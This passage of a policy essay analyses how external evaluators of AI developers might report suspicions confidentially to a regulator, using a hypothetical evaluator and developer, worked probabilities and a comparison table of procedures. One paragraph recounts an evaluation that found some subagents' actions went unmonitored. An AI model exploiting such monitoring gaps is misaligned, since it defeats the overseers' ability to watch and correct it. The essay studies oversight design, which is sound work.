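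Real evaluators are seldom so independent. Two of them can make the same mistake because they read the same misleading document, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. But when a team divides its work, only one member may ever see the evidence, and Iris's complaint about the failure records could stay in escrow for years. The intermediary would need a way to release a single complaint when the possible harm was severe, even though this would expose its author.

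### Errors, grudges, secrets and delay

Birch could correct a mistake in Iris's report in an afternoon if shown a draft. If the report is kept from Birch, the same mistake could make officials suspicious of Birch for years, and the next evaluator to read the file might come to share their suspicion.

Brundage and colleagues want other auditors with the full report and the same access to be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions, which is another check that could partly replace a reply. If Iris had to name the records behind each claim, a second evaluator could look at them before the authority formed a view of Birch. This would expose a misread document but would not settle a dispute about what a manager said in a meeting.

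Secrecy also lets an evaluator with a grudge, such as someone who wanted another year at Birch and didn't get it, write a damaging report without fear that Birch will contradict it. An evaluator with financial ties to a competitor could do the same for money. The report should therefore be secret from the developer, but the authority should know who wrote it, so that it can ask about conflicts of interest and notice if one evaluator condemns every developer. The authority could also penalise lies, as long as it didn't penalise honest mistakes.

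A developer's lawyers would worry more about trade secrets, since a company can't redact a report it can't read. But the report needn't contain the secrets. Iris can write, "Ask for the failure records from March to June and compare them with the test results," without describing how Birch trains its models. The authority can then read the records on Birch's systems. Her report would also need to be protected from public-records requests, as employees' warnings are in California.

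Even writing the report privately would be hard, because the METR and Apollo teams work on the developers' computers. Charnock and colleagues list activity logs, limits on taking copies away, and rules for reviewing evaluators' notes among the ways to protect a developer's information, but warn that too much control over notes would undermine an evaluator's independence. Iris couldn't safely type a confidential report on a laptop that Birch monitors, and if she wrote it at home without her notes, she would have to rely on memory. The authority could solve this by giving her a secure computer to use inside Birch and a sealed place there to keep her notes until she leaves.

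The most serious danger is that the authority does nothing. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in 2026, it found a bug that left the actions of some subagents (AI agents that other agents start) unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed the bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it. If METR had saved it for a confidential report, the bug would have remained until an official read the report, understood it and told Anthropic.

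Evaluators should therefore tell the developer immediately about any fault that it can fix. The confidential report would then mainly cover doubts about the developer's honesty, cooperation and management, much as the confidential section of a bank examination report does. Some findings should be both disclosed to the developer and included in the confidential report. For example, a missing log may be a technical fault or evidence of concealment.

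An authority with too few staff could waste most of the extra warnings that secrecy produces. In the earlier example, open reporting without a useful reply produced 80 warnings and secret reporting produced 180. If the authority could investigate only 80 of the 180 and chose them at random, it would find about 64 real problems, the same number as under open reporting. To benefit from secrecy, it would need more investigators or a good way to pick the most serious warnings.

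### Letting the developer reply after the authority has the report

A two-stage procedure could keep most of the candour and still give the developer a chance to respond. The evaluator would first report privately to the authority. The authority would later tell the developer the substance of the accusation, without showing it the report or naming the author.

Suppose Iris reports that Birch's managers told staff to leave certain failures out of the records. The authority waits until it has other questions for Birch, and then asks for a year of records, which Birch must preserve. It waits until it has received them to tell Birch that some failures from March to June appear to be missing. Birch has 30 days to explain. If Birch produces the missing entries from another system, the authority writes this next to Iris's claim and closes the matter. If Birch can't explain the gap, the authority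 can interview staff or order Birch to change its procedures.

The order matters because Birch can answer the accusation but cannot stop it from reaching someone with power to act. Charnock and colleagues would take a concern to the developer first and to a government last. This lets the developer fix the problem quickly, but the evaluator must confront the developer before anyone outside knows. Apollo can face the same difficulty under OpenAI's attestation rule.

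The table shows the results of applying the earlier figures to each procedure, on the assumption that a developer's reply removes the same share of mistaken suspicions whether it comes before or after the evaluator's report.

| Procedure | Real problems reported, out of 200 | Mistaken warnings left after any reply | Chance that a warning is right | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
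| Developer reads the report and replies | 64 | 6 | 91% | 15% |
| Developer never learns of the accusation | 144 | 36 | 80% | 7% |
| Authority reads first, developer replies later | 144 | 14 | 91% | 7% |

The two-stage procedure looks best here partly because of the assumption that evaluators would pass on 90% of their suspicions. Iris knows that Birch will eventually hear the substance of her complaint and may guess that it came from her. If this led evaluators to pass on only 65%, a clean report would leave about an 11% chance of a problem. That is still better than the 15% under open reporting, but by a much smaller margin.

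A skilful reply could also persuade officials to dismiss correct warnings. The developer has better lawyers than the authority, and it knows its own systems. If Birch and companies like it persuaded officials to dismiss a quarter of the 144 correct warnings, about 88% of the remaining warnings would still be correct, but the authority would have dismissed 36 real problems. Officials should therefore check a reply against the records, preferably with help from a technical expert who works for neither the developer nor the original evaluator.

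Sometimes the authority couldn't describe the accusation without revealing its source. If only Iris and one engineer had heard the manager's instruction, even a vague question could expose them. The authority might look for the same evidence elsewhere or, with their consent, accept the risk. If neither was possible, it could use the report to decide where to inspect next. But it should not punish Birch based on the report, because Birch would have had no chance to answer.

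Developers could accept a two-stage procedure in their next contracts if a suitable authority agreed to receive the reports, but they have little commercial reason to. Charnock and colleagues warn that the mere possibility of reports to a government may make developers less willing to admit evaluators. Legislators could prevent refusals by requiring every large developer to accept the same procedure.

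The authority could also use the first few years to test whether the secrecy was worthwhile. It could compare each confidential report with what the same evaluator had published and told the developer, then check the claims that appeared only in the confidential report. If those claims were few or mostly wrong, evaluators had probably been candid already, and the authority could stop asking for confidential reports.
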